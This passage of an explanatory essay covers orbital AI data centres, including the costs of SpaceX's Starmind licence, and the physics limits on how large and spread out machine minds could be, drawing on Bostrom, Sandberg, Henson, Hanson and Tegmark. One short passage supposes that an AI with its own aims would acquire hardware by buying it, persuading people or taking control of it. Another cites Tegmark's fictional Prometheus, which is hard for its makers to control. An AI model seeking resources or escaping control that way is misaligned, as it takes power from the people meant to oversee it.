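SpaceX is in a better position than Google because it would pay only the cost of its own launches. Google's researchers estimate that this cost could fall to $60 per kilogram if SpaceX used each part of a Starship ten times, or $15 if it did so a hundred times. The table shows the cost of launching a gigawatt of satellites at several prices per kilogram, assuming they weigh as much per kilowatt as a Starlink, or about 20,500 tonnes in total.

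| Launch price per kilogram | Cost of launching one gigawatt |
|---|---|
| $3,600 (Falcon 9 today) | $74 billion |
| $200 (Google's target) | $4.1 billion |
| $60 (SpaceX's possible own cost) | $1.2 billion |

At today's price, launch alone would cost nearly twice Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion for a complete data centre on the ground, but at either of the lower prices, launch would be a small part of the total cost.

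Even at those prices, orbit might not be cheaper overall. Google's calculation covers launch but not the cost of building the satellites. The possible saving is also limited, because electricity is a fairly small part of the cost of AI computing. Epoch AI's figure includes $26 billion for servers and networks, or $5.2 billion a year if they last five years. Electricity for a gigawatt costs between $0.6 billion and $3 billion a year at the prices above.

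Dealing with broken chips could use up much of that saving. Technicians replace them on the ground, but in orbit the simplest solution is to carry spare servers. Ten per cent more servers would cost about $0.5 billion a year, almost as much as a gigawatt of the cheapest electricity.

Upgrading chips is also more expensive in orbit. If computing per watt keeps improving by 40 per cent a year, new chips will be about five times as efficient after five years. A company on the ground can swap them in, but in orbit it would have to launch new panels and radiators too.

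Both companies have an interest in the idea, but SpaceX warned its investors that its orbital AI plans were unproven and might never be commercially viable, according to a Reuters report cited by the trade publication Via Satellite (2026). Orbital computing is too expensive today. It has the best chance of becoming competitive if Starship becomes fully reusable and data centres on the ground still have to wait years for power.

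### SpaceX's Starmind

SpaceX's plan is far larger than Google's. On 30 January 2026, the company asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio frequencies in the United States, for permission to operate up to a million satellites as an orbital data centre. The FCC's public notice (2026) quotes SpaceX as calling the system a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use all the power of its star.

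The FCC approved the system, now called Starmind, on 25 November. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) gives the size of each satellite as 70 to 75 metres, about the length of a jumbo jet, and the altitudes as 500 to 1,002 kilometres. The FCC's notice of the application gives the same minimum altitude. The licence allows six combinations of altitude and orbital tilt, according to *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026).

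However, EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) reports that the FCC granted only part of the application and deferred the rest. Four of the six proposed altitude bands are above 600 kilometres, where SpaceX still needs to submit a plan for dealing with debris, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026). Thin air drags dead satellites down from low orbits within a few years, but higher up they can stay in orbit for decades.

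The licence also sets deadlines, which stop companies from holding on to frequencies that others could use. The table also shows how many satellites SpaceX would have to launch per day, on average, to meet each deadline if it only just met the previous one.

| Deadline | Satellites launched by then | Average per day since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 | – |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 | 137 |
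| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 | 365 |
| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 684 |

SpaceX could therefore keep the licence for seven years with a single satellite, but would then have to launch the rest extremely fast. It would also have to replace old satellites. If each lasted five years, keeping a million in orbit would take about 550 new ones every day.

Starmind's total power depends on the satellites' design. A strip of solar panels 75 metres long and 5 metres wide would supply about 100 kilowatts. A million satellites with such strips would generate about 100 gigawatts, which is nearly twice the average power of all the world's data centres in 2025 but less than a thousandth of a trillionth of the Sun's output. If they weighed as much per kilowatt as Starlink satellites, each would weigh about two tonnes, and replacing them all every five years would take five or six Starship flights a day.

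### Objections to Starmind

Amazon, the satellite company Viasat and the American Astronomical Society opposed the application, according to Slashdot's *SpaceX Wins FCC Approval To Deploy 1 Million Orbital Data Center Satellites* (2026). Amazon and Viasat have their own satellite networks, and Amazon also rents out data centres on the ground, so both have commercial reasons to object as well as an interest in avoiding collisions and radio interference. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* reports that the licence restricts Starmind's use of radio frequencies and includes safeguards against interference, but that questions remain about crowded orbits and the protection of existing networks.

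In *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly*, Boucher (2026) reports that the first Starmind satellites would fly just below Canadian ones. The Secure World Foundation, which studies the sustainable use of space, asked the FCC to also consider pollution from launches and from satellites burning up in the atmosphere.

The astronomers object that the satellites will interfere with telescopes and spoil the night sky. Satellites reflect sunlight, and large ones in constant sunlight could be visible for much of the night. In a statement that Smith quotes, the society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" and that the decision would undermine decades of public investment in observatories.

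In its March reply to critics, *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), SpaceX argues that demand for AI computing is surging and that satellites can meet it with abundant solar energy and radiative cooling. The FCC did not weigh these benefits against harm to astronomy because it ruled that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction.

### A compact cluster or a shell around the Earth

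Suncatcher and Starmind would spread computing over very different distances. A signal could cross Google's Suncatcher cluster in a few microseconds. Starmind's satellites would surround the Earth, so a signal between two on opposite sides would have to travel around the planet through other satellites. The table compares the two, assuming that Starmind uses laser links as fast as those on today's Starlink satellites.

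| | Across a Suncatcher cluster | Between opposite sides of Starmind |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 2 kilometres | 22,000 to 23,000 kilometres |
| One-way delay | 7 microseconds | 72 to 77 milliseconds |
| Speed of one link | 9.6 terabits per second | 100 gigabits per second |
| Time to send a trillion-parameter gradient at 16 bits per parameter | 1.7 seconds | 160 seconds |

The difference would matter most for tightly coupled work. If a training method needed 400 sequential exchanges per batch, signal delay would add about 3 milliseconds to each batch across the cluster and 29 seconds across the shell. Even methods that exchange a gradient only once per batch would be slow on Starmind unless it had much faster links.

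Inference would suit the shell well. At NVIDIA's figure of 40,000 GPUs per 100 megawatts, a 28-kilowatt satellite could power 11 Rubin GPUs with about 3.2 terabytes of memory in total. That is enough to run a trillion-parameter model, so each satellite could answer users on its own. The answers would also need little bandwidth. In a 2023 NASA test, a satellite sent data to the ground by laser at 200 gigabits per second, fast enough to transfer the whole one-terabyte model in 40 seconds.

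*Space AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes combining widely spread satellites, which would handle communications and computing near users, with tight formations in dawn-dusk orbits, which would serve as the main data centres. SpaceX could also fly some of its satellites in close groups. In any such system, software would have to cope with changing connections, power and temperatures, which *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) identifies as an unsolved engineering problem.

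Inference is likely to move into orbit before large training runs do, because it can start with a single satellite, tolerates occasional errors and does not need the fast laser links that Google has so far tested only in a laboratory.

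## Why might machine minds grow far larger than brains?

Four arguments suggest that machine minds will be much larger than brains: they don't have to fit inside a body, their signals travel faster, more computation makes them more capable, and more computation helps with almost any aim. The first two show only that machine minds could be large. The other two are reasons to build large systems, but they favour large training sites and fleets more than a single large mind.

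### The skull and 20 watts

A human brain has a volume of about 1.4 litres and runs on roughly 20 watts. It has to fit inside a skull, and the body has to feed it, cool it and carry it. A computer has none of these restrictions. Colossus 2's 1,246 megawatts of IT power could power 62 million brains.

Computers have no skull to confine them, but the skull is probably not what limits the size of brains. *Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014) reviews the possible limits on primate brains. Blood carries heat away from the brain, and a stronger circulation could supply and cool a larger one. Hofman cites an estimate that heat and energy would not limit the human brain until it was at least ten times its present size. He also doubts that the width of the mother's pelvis sets the limit, since much of the brain's growth can happen after birth.

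Wiring is a more serious problem. If every unit in a network has its own connection to every other unit, the number of connections is:

connections = units × (units − 1)

If every unit connected directly to every other, ten units would need 90 connections and a thousand would need 999,000. Brains avoid most of this growth by connecting each unit to only some of the others. Even so, the long fibres that join distant regions take up a greater share of larger brains. They fill 22 per cent of a 0.1-litre monkey brain and about 35 per cent of a human brain, and in Hofman's model they would fill 65 per cent of a 10-litre brain.

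Hofman estimates that a primate brain's processing capacity would peak at a volume of about 3.5 litres, two to three times the size of a human brain. Beyond that, the brain's outer layer and its wiring would start to squeeze out the other parts. Hofman extrapolates from living primates and assumes the basic design stays the same, so the estimate does not apply to computers.

Large computers have a wiring problem too, and engineers solve it similarly, by keeping the fastest links inside each rack. But a company can keep adding racks, cables and power stations, which an animal cannot do.

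However, removing a limit does not create a reason to grow. Pocket calculators don't need to fit inside a skull either, yet people still make them small. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly argues that studies of what is physically possible can predict, at best, what will happen if people want it to.

### Bostrom's comparison of signal speeds

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compares how large a brain and a computer could be if a signal had to travel between any two parts and back within 10 milliseconds. That leaves 5 milliseconds each way. Nerve signals travel at no more than about 120 metres per second, so:

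greatest width = 120 metres per second × 0.005 seconds = 0.6 metres

volume of a sphere = 4/3 × π × (0.3 metres)³ ≈ 0.11 cubic metres

For electronic systems, Bostrom assumes signals at 70 per cent of the speed of light, or about 210,000 kilometres per second:

greatest width = 210,000 kilometres per second × 0.005 seconds = 1,050 kilometres

volume of a sphere = 4/3 × π × (525,000 metres)³ ≈ 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres

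Both volumes match the figures in the book, which describes the larger as about the size of a dwarf planet. The dwarf planet Ceres is about 940 kilometres across.

Existing networks are slower than this. At the speed of NVIDIA's link between Chicago and Ashburn, a signal could make a round trip in 10 milliseconds between sites up to about 480 kilometres apart.

However, 0.11 cubic metres is about 80 times the volume of a human brain. If signal speed set the limit on brain size, brains should be much larger, so something else must be limiting them.

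Very few nerve fibres in the brain carry signals at anywhere near 120 metres per second. Liewald, Miller and colleagues (2014), in *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*, used an electron microscope to measure the diameters of the long fibres that connect distant parts of the brain's outer layer, in three human brains and one monkey's. In fibres with an insulating sheath, signal speed rises roughly in proportion to diameter, reaching about 50 metres per second at 10 micrometres. Most of the average diameters in the human samples were below 1 micrometre. A typical fibre of 0.6 micrometres would therefore carry signals at only about 3 metres per second.

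The table repeats Bostrom's calculation for several speeds. The speed of 27 metres per second is the fastest that Liewald and colleagues cite for fibres in this part of a monkey's brain.

| Signal | Speed (metres per second) | Greatest width | Volume of a sphere (litres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical long fibre in a human brain | 3 | 1.5 centimetres | 0.002 |
| Fast fibre in a monkey brain | 27 | 13.5 centimetres | 1.3 |
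| Bostrom's figure for nerves | 120 | 60 centimetres | 113 |
| Bostrom's figure for electronics | 210,000,000 | 1,050 kilometres | 6 × 10²⁰ |

If fibres carry signals at 27 metres per second, the greatest volume that Bostrom's 10-millisecond limit allows is close to the size of a human brain. That makes it more plausible that signal speed limits brain size, but the match could be a coincidence, because 10 milliseconds is not a strict requirement. *The brain timewise* gives a range of 3 to 300 milliseconds for signals between the two halves of the human brain, so many of them take far longer than the limit allows. Slow fibres may even be useful, as Liewald and colleagues suggest that a wide range of delays could help the brain recognise patterns that unfold over time, such as the sounds of speech.

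Thicker fibres would not solve the problem, because they take up too much room. Suppose a brain became twice as wide and its signals still had to cross it in the same time. They would need to travel twice as fast, so each fibre would have to be twice as thick as well as twice as long:

volume of each fibre = 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as large

The brain's volume would also be eight times as large, so it could fit no more of these fibres than before. In practice, large brains thicken only a small fraction of their fibres. Light travels no faster in a thicker glass fibre, so computers avoid this trade-off.

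Bostrom's main conclusion therefore still holds despite the objection. Changing the 10-millisecond limit would change both volumes by the same factor, and using realistic speeds for nerves would increase the computer's advantage. But a machine that thinks faster than a brain may not tolerate the same delay. Anders Sandberg, who has studied the physics of planet-sized computers, points out that faster systems have to be smaller to avoid excessive delays.

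No one could fill the larger sphere with today's hardware either. At the power density of Microsoft's racks, it would use more than 6 × 10²² watts, about 350,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A machine would run out of energy long before signal speed limited its growth.

### What more computation buys

A stronger reason to build large systems is that more computation makes them more capable. Researchers measure how badly a language model predicts text with a number called its loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the usual relationship between loss and computation:

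loss = floor + A × computation^(−α)

The floor is the loss that would remain however much computation the developers used. The loss above the floor is the reducible loss, and the exponent α determines how quickly it falls. This relationship is called a power law. Researchers find A and α by training models of different sizes.

Researchers at Meta give a recent example. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, trained language models with up to 7 billion parameters and found an exponent of 0.091 in one set of experiments. The computation needed to halve the reducible loss is then:

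2^(1 ÷ 0.091) ≈ 2,000 times as much

Halving the reducible loss again would take another 2,000-fold increase in computation, or 4 million times the original amount. This result is very sensitive to the exponent. With an exponent of 0.18, about twice as large, halving the reducible loss would take only about 50 times as much computation. The table shows how much of the reducible loss would remain with each exponent.

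| Computation | Remaining with an exponent of 0.091 | Remaining with an exponent of 0.18 |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100% | 100% |
| 10× | 81% | 66% |
| 100× | 66% | 44% |
| 1,000× | 53% | 29% |
| 10,000× | 43% | 19% |

The difference between the exponents has a large effect on physical size. The earlier example of a 30-day training run on 77 racks would draw roughly 14 megawatts. If the exponent were 0.18, halving the reducible loss with the same chips and deadline would take about 0.7 gigawatts, less than Stargate Abilene has now. With an exponent of 0.091, it would take 28 gigawatts, half of what all the world's data centres together drew on average in 2025. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the smaller site would cost about $27 billion and the larger about $1.1 trillion.

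Power laws are a much better argument for large training sites than for large running minds, because the model would grow much less than the site that trained it. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes research showing that developers should increase parameters and training text at the same rate. Computation is proportional to parameters multiplied by text, so a 2,000-fold increase in computation would mean about 45 times as many parameters. A model with one trillion parameters would grow to 45 trillion. At one byte each, they would take up 45 terabytes, which would fit in the memory of three Vera Rubin racks.

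### How far the returns continue

Power laws have been reliable so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the relationship between computation and performance has held while models grew by a factor of a million. Bu and colleagues predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model throughout its training with an error below half a per cent, though they extrapolated only a short way, from models with 1.2 to 4.2 billion parameters.

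Nothing guarantees that the pattern will continue. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats a power law as a description of a limited range of experiments, because different conditions can give different exponents. Under an older law in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, doubling the number of parameters cuts the loss by only about 5 per cent, so halving the loss takes roughly 10,000 times as many parameters.

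A lower loss also does not translate directly into greater ability. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) finds that among the largest models, ten times as much computation adds only one or two percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. But the fitted curve levels off near 95 per cent, and scores on any test flatten as they approach the maximum, even if the models are still improving at harder work. The result is therefore weak evidence that ability in general has reached a limit.

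The commercial evidence is also mixed. OpenAI discontinued its GPT-4.5 model even though its technical improvements matched the scaling laws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes this as a sign that more computation may not always bring proportionate economic returns.

Diminishing returns could lead to smaller or larger machines, depending on how much the next improvement is worth. If a company can earn $100 billion from halving the reducible loss, it will build the $27 billion site but not the $1.1 trillion one. If the improvement is worth several trillion dollars, for example because it lets AI systems do most scientific research, the company could justify an enormous site even with the worse exponent. Low returns would then make the site larger, because the company would need more hardware to get the same improvement.

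### What a bigger brain might do

Loss is an average over many predictions, so a large new ability could reduce it only slightly. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram looks for abilities that might appear only in larger brains. Humans, with about 100 billion neurons, can combine words to express new meanings, but cats, with roughly 100 million by Wolfram's figure, apparently cannot. Wolfram asks what 100 trillion neurons would make possible.

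One likely benefit of a larger mind is having more concepts. Human languages tend to have around 30,000 common words, and a larger brain might use millions. Artificial neural networks already form millions of internal patterns that resemble concepts, most of which have no name in any human language. It is uncertain how many would be useful outside the network.

A larger brain could probably also hold more in mind at once. Adults can keep about five to seven items in working memory, which limits how complicated a sentence they can follow. Wolfram expects that more working memory would allow more deeply nested sentences, and that larger brains could build longer chains of abstract ideas. They could also hold knowledge from many more fields and find connections that no single person knows enough to notice.

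These gains could come with slower decisions. Animals with smaller brains generally react faster, and Wolfram expects a brain to take longer to decide if it processes more data first. He thinks better education could provide some of the gains without a larger brain. In his experience, programming ideas that once seemed obscure became familiar as more people learned them.

The main limit in Wolfram's essay is computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if the only general way to find out what it will do is to work through every step. Brains can function despite this limit because parts of the world have regularities that allow shortcuts. For example, an astronomer can calculate where a planet will be next year without following its path minute by minute. A larger brain could hold more shortcuts, but where none exists, it would have little advantage over a smaller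 brain with a computer. Adding hardware might not help either, because each step has to wait for the one before.

Wolfram's predictions are plausible, but they rest mostly on analogies with animals and with neural networks that gained new abilities as they grew. Brain size alone is a poor guide to ability in animals. A sperm whale's brain is about five times as large as a human's, yet whales have no technology. Wolfram allows for this by comparing a brain's size with the amount of sensory information it receives, since larger bodies supply more. This correction is hard to apply to an AI system, because its designers can choose how much information it receives.

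### Why demand might keep growing

Computing is useful for almost any purpose. A drug company can use it to test more molecules, a bank to check more transactions and an army to analyse more images. An AI system with its own aims would have similar reasons to acquire more. Bostrom uses the term "instrumental convergence" for the tendency of agents with very different final goals to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and improving their own thinking.

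The argument is stronger for software than for people because software can be copied. Raising and educating a person takes about two decades, but a company can turn new accelerators into extra workers almost immediately by loading a trained model onto them.

A rough calculation shows how large demand could become. Suppose each of the world's 8 billion people had one AI assistant running all the time, with the computing power of a human brain. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a brain, and with Vera Rubin racks running at 40 per cent of their peak speed and drawing 180 kilowatts each:

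power per assistant = 10¹⁵ ÷ (1.26 × 10¹⁸ × 0.4) × 180,000 watts ≈ 360 watts

360 watts × 8 billion ≈ 2.9 terawatts

That is about four-fifths of the world's current electricity generation. The result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power. Bostrom gives a range from 10¹⁴ operations per second, based on the computing needed to imitate the retina, to 10¹⁷, based on the number of connections between neurons and how often they carry signals. Across that range, the assistants would need from 0.3 to 290 terawatts, although more efficient chips would reduce these figures.

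The argument is weaker for aims that a limited amount of computing can achieve. Suppose an AI system has to solve one problem, and each extra machine halves its chance of failing. With ten machines, it would fail about once in a thousand attempts. An eleventh would cost as much as the first but would lower the chance of failure by only 0.05 percentage points. If the machines cost anything, the system would soon have no reason to add more. Aims with no upper limit, such as making as much money as possible, justify more computing as long as it brings in more than it costs.

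Voters, governments and investors can also refuse to support more computing. An AI system that wanted more hardware would have to buy it, persuade somebody to provide it or take control of it. Instrumental convergence is about what such a system would have reason to want, not whether it would get it.

Even unlimited demand for computing would not necessarily produce larger minds. Bostrom imagines a planet with a million times the Earth's population and the same communications technology. If one person in ten billion is a genius like Newton or Einstein, that planet would have 700,000 of them alive at once. Its inhabitants would make discoveries very quickly, but they would still be separate minds of ordinary size.

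A larger single mind would be worth building for problems that many smaller minds cannot divide among themselves. Bostrom suggests that some problems have so many interdependent parts that no number of ordinary human minds could solve them by working separately. Nobody knows how common such problems are, or whether a larger model would solve them better than a smaller one given more time.

So far, demand has increased the number of model copies much more clearly than the size of each copy. OpenAI's fleet grew about ninefold in 2024 and 2025, but a copy of a model as large as Kimi K3 still needs only eight GPUs.

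## How far apart can the parts of one mind be?

If every part of a mind needs the latest results from all the others, the mind can be no wider than the distance a signal travels in one step of its thinking. For a computer that takes a billion steps a second, that distance is about 30 centimetres. A computer the size of the Earth could work as a unit, but only at about 25 steps a second. Larger or faster systems have to let their parts work alone for long periods, and writers disagree about whether the result would be one mind or many.

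### The delay ratio

Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, compares the time a signal takes to cross a system with the time the system takes for one step of processing:

delay ratio = length ÷ (signal speed × time per step)

When the ratio is well below one, results arrive in time for the next step. When it is far above one, each part could complete many steps before results arrive from the others, so it has to wait or continue with old information.

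For the human brain, Sandberg uses a length of 0.1 metres, a signal speed of 100 metres per second and a step of one millisecond:

0.1 ÷ (100 × 0.001) = 1

Most long nerve fibres are much slower than that, but most neurons also fire far less than a thousand times a second. Sandberg's later blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* (a Jupiter brain is a planet-sized computer) uses delays of up to 100 milliseconds and a top firing rate of about 100 times a second, which puts the brain's ratio between 0.1 and 10. For a microprocessor with nanosecond (billionth of a second) steps, the post gives a ratio of about 0.3. The 1999 paper put the microprocessor's ratio between 0.001 and 0.01, but warned that the problem was growing.

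The ratio also sets a maximum size. The longest path across a sphere of radius R is 2R, so if a signal has to cross it at the speed of light, c, within one step of length t:

2R ÷ c < t, and therefore R < tc ÷ 2

If one part has to send a request and wait for the answer, the limit is half as large. The table gives the maximum radius for several step times.

| Time per step | Steps per second | Largest radius |
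|---|---|---|
| 1 femtosecond | 10¹⁵ | 0.15 micrometres |
| 1 nanosecond | 1 billion | 15 centimetres |
| 1 microsecond | 1 million | 150 metres |
| 1 millisecond | 1,000 | 150 kilometres |
| 0.04 seconds | 25 | 6,000 kilometres (about the size of the Earth) |

Signals travel more slowly in optical fibre, so a system wired with it would have to be about a third smaller.

A femtosecond is roughly the shortest step possible in ordinary matter, because molecules start to break up if they change state more than once per femtosecond. A diamond sphere with a radius of 0.15 micrometres contains about 2.5 billion atoms. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, considers one bit per atom the likely limit for storage. At that density, the sphere would hold about 0.3 gigabytes, far less than the one terabyte needed to store a model with a trillion parameters. A machine that synchronised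 all its parts at the fastest possible rate would therefore be too small to hold a large model.

### What counts as a step

The delay ratio depends heavily on the length of the step used to calculate it. Sandberg gives the internet a ratio of about 3, only slightly higher than the brain's. That ratio is consistent with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a step of a tenth of a second, about as long as a quick human reaction. With a nanosecond step, the same delay would give a ratio of 300 million.

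A language model has the same ambiguity. If it writes 1,000 words (about 1,300 tokens) in ten seconds, each token takes about 8 milliseconds. With the whole token as one step, and signals in fibre, the largest radius is:

0.008 seconds × 200,000 kilometres per second ÷ 2 = 800 kilometres

But a model with 100 layers and two multiplications per layer has to do 200 multiplications in sequence for each token. That leaves 40 microseconds for each one and reduces the radius to 4 kilometres. Chips that share every multiplication could therefore be spread across a campus, but not across sites hundreds of kilometres apart unless the model ran much more slowly. Sites that split the model by layers instead could be much further apart.

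At a ratio of one, the chips can spend as long waiting as computing, so a company would normally keep them much closer together than these limits. The calculation still shows that no single maximum distance applies to a whole AI system, because its parts exchange results at very different rates.

### Distances for a faster mind

The same delay would seem longer to a mind that thinks faster than a human. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, roughly estimates how fast machines could think. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. If it took a thousand transistor operations in a row to match one nerve signal, a machine could still think 10,000 times as fast as a person. This illustrates what the hardware might allow, and it leaves out the computation that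 determines whether a neuron fires.

The table gives signal times for several distances, and how long they would seem to minds running 10,000 and a million times as fast as a human. The campus and the linked sites use fibre, and the other signals travel in a straight line at the speed of light.

| Distance | One-way signal time | At 10,000 times human speed | At 1,000,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
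| Across a campus (2 kilometres) | 10 microseconds | 0.1 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Between linked sites (1,000 kilometres) | 5 milliseconds | 50 seconds | 1.4 hours |
| Through the Earth (12,700 kilometres) | 42 milliseconds | 7 minutes | 12 hours |
| To the Moon | 1.3 seconds | 3.6 hours | 15 days |
| To the Sun | 8.3 minutes | 58 days | 16 years |

No cable runs straight through the Earth, so a signal to the opposite side would have to follow 20,000 kilometres of fibre around the surface. The trip would take a tenth of a second, which would seem like 17 minutes to the slower of these two minds.

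Nearby events would also seem slow to a fast mind. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* about a mind that runs 10,000 times as fast as a human and watches a friend drop a teacup. A cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which would seem to this mind to last an hour and a quarter. Bostrom imagines it ordering a replacement, reading some scientific papers and taking a nap before the cup lands.

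Present models are much slower than this. One that writes 1,000 words in ten seconds is about 40 times as fast as a person speaking at 150 words a minute. At 40 times human speed, a signal through the Earth would seem to take 1.7 seconds, a delay that is noticeable in conversation but would not seriously hinder working together.

### The trade between size and speed

Keith Henson, an engineer and early campaigner for space settlement, used this effect to argue that fast minds would live close together. Henson's 2012 article *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* imagines people who have copied their minds into computers and run them a million times as fast. For a conversation to feel natural, Henson allows a round-trip delay of two seconds as the speakers experience it, or one second each way:

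greatest distance = 300,000 kilometres per second × 1 second ÷ 1,000,000 = 300 metres

The whole community would therefore have to fit inside a sphere 300 metres wide. Henson places the minds in a single layer on its surface, so that seawater can cool them, and gives each one a cube 10 centimetres wide. The surface has an area of about 283,000 square metres, so at 100 minds per square metre it would hold about 28 million.

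Running the minds ten times as fast would make the sphere a tenth as wide, with a hundredth of the surface:

| Speed compared with a human | Greatest width | Largest community |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 kilometres | 280 billion |
| 100,000 | 3 kilometres | 2.8 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 300 metres | 28 million |
| 10,000,000 | 30 metres | 280,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 3 metres | 2,800 |

The widths follow from the speed of light, but the populations depend on Henson's layout. If minds could fill the whole volume of the 300-metre sphere, about 14 billion would fit.

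Henson concludes that nobody would build a computer around a star, or even one the size of the Moon. The article overstates some of the delays, though. For a mind running at a million times human speed, it gives a wait of 2,169 years for a reply from the far side of the Earth's orbit, but light makes the round trip in about 2,000 seconds, which would seem like 63 years. That is still far too long for a conversation, but people have kept institutions going for longer. Henson wrote on a mailing list in 2024 that things "might go differently". In the same exchange, Resch (2024, *Upload/Download*) agreed with the original conclusion and expected future minds to live in small local clusters, with copies elsewhere in case of accidents.

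The economist Robin Hanson rejects two of Henson's assumptions in a reply, *Henson On Ems*. Henson expected people to run their minds as fast as possible because quick thinking is attractive. Hanson argues that minds that reproduce by copying would not devote that much to sex, and that a mind running a million times as fast should cost a million times as much. Hanson also doubts that the range of easy conversation determines the size of a culture or a city. There were integrated cultures when messages took weeks, and there are many separate cultures now that messages are almost instant. City size has depended more on how far people can travel in an hour.

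Hanson's own picture appears in a book about "ems", computer emulations of individual human brains. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expects a typical em to run about a thousand times as fast as a human. Ems at this speed could meet in virtual reality without a noticeable delay if they were within 15 kilometres of each other. The distance matches a round trip of a tenth of a second as the ems experience it:

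300,000 kilometres per second × 0.1 seconds ÷ (2 × 1,000) = 15 kilometres

By Hanson's standard, minds running a million times as fast as humans would have to be within 15 metres of each other, rather than Henson's 300. Hanson's limit is stricter because he bases it on human reaction time rather than on a tolerable pause in a telephone call.

Ems running at a thousand times human speed could still fill a large city. Hanson expects most of them to live in a few big, dense ones, with faster ems often near the centre. Their speeds would fall into groups, each about eight times as fast as the next slower one, and a city might have separate districts for different speeds. Managers would run faster than most workers because they have more to coordinate.

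Cost is a stronger reason than etiquette or attraction to expect minds to run well below the maximum speed. If cost is proportional to speed, one mind at a million times human speed would cost as much as a thousand minds at a thousand times human speed. The single fast mind would be worth buying only for work that the thousand could not share. No one has emulated a human brain, so the speeds in Hanson's cities are speculative, but the tradeoff between speed and distance applies to any machine that has to exchange information often.

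### Would a vast system break up?

These calculations describe limits on conversations between minds. Henson thinks a similar limit applies inside a mind, because it cannot "be of one mind" if much of it is unaware of the current situation.

*Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, a post from around 2011 on the discussion site LessWrong, supports this view with the history of languages. When messengers took months to cross a continent, groups produced new words and beliefs faster than they could share them, so languages and cultures split. The post divides communication delay by the cycle time of a neuron, about a millisecond. The ratio was above a billion for early humans and is around a hundred today. For minds running a million times as fast, it would be about 100 million again, roughly what it was before the telegraph.

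The analogy is weaker for an AI system than for a human society, because its designers can choose what its parts have in common. A company can send the same update to every data centre, while villages had no such way to keep their dialects the same. Still, the parts of a large system may develop different goals. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes a fictional AI called Prometheus that runs on computers around the world and has to prevent "mind fragmentation" by giving all its modules goals and incentives to act together. He compares this with the problem that Prometheus's makers had in controlling it.

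### Fast parts in a slow whole

Sandberg thinks a large mind could avoid fragmentation by working at several speeds, as the human brain does. The brain's low-level systems handle most perception and movement quickly, and slower systems step in only when necessary. People still experience themselves as a single mind, even though some of their actions begin several hundred milliseconds before they become aware of them. Sandberg adds that people keep this sense of unity even after losing the main connection between the two halves of the brain. That example is less clear, because in some experiments the two halves respond separately.

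A planet-sized machine could have more levels than a brain. The step times in the first table suggest one arrangement:

1. Units with a radius of 15 centimetres synchronise every nanosecond.
2. Groups with a radius of 150 metres synchronise every microsecond.
3. Regions with a radius of 150 kilometres synchronise every millisecond.
4. The whole planet synchronises every 0.04 seconds.

Each of the smallest units would take 40 million steps for every step of the whole. The top level could therefore set goals and settle conflicts, but not direct the details. Engineers use a simpler version of this arrangement in DiLoCo, where distant sites train for hundreds of steps between exchanges.

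Sandberg's paper includes two designs with much larger delay ratios. One is a diamond-like sphere with a radius of 9,000 kilometres, whose parts switch in a picosecond (a thousandth of a nanosecond). A part that synchronised at every step could be at most 0.3 millimetres wide, and the sphere's delay ratio would be about 40 billion. The other is a Dyson sphere, a swarm of structures around a star that captures most of its light. If it were at the Earth's distance from the Sun, the average delay between its parts would be 11 minutes, and the ratio would be nearly 700 trillion.

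Such a system might not seem slow to itself. According to *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, the universe could seem to move at a convenient speed to a civilisation of very fast members, even if it seemed frozen to each member.

Tegmark similarly concludes that an Earth-sized AI could have about ten global thoughts a second, roughly as many as a person, because a message takes about a tenth of a second to cross the Earth and return. A galaxy-sized AI could have one every 100,000 years or so. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, which would have allowed about 138,000 such thoughts so far. Tegmark's figure of about a hundred seems to be a mistake.

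Large AI systems would therefore have a strong incentive to give each task to the smallest part that could handle it, as people leave blinking to a reflex. Tegmark thinks central control of everyday decisions would be hopeless even on one planet. To a small AI that performs a billion operations a second, a wait of a tenth of a second would feel like four months, so asking a planetary AI for permission would be like writing to Europe in the time of Columbus. However, this comparison treats every operation as a complete thought. If a thought took a thousand operations, as the LessWrong post assumes, the wait would feel like just under three hours. The small AI would still need some independence, but it could ask for instructions far more often than Tegmark's comparison suggests.

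Whether the whole would be conscious is much less certain. Tegmark discusses integrated information theory, which links consciousness to how strongly a system combines information. The theory implies that the parts of a conscious whole cannot be conscious themselves. If it is right, many small conscious AIs that communicated well enough to become one mind would lose their separate experiences. Conscious minds could exist inside larger ones, at every scale, if the theory is wrong. It is controversial, and no experiment has settled whether it is right.

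### A small core with a large memory
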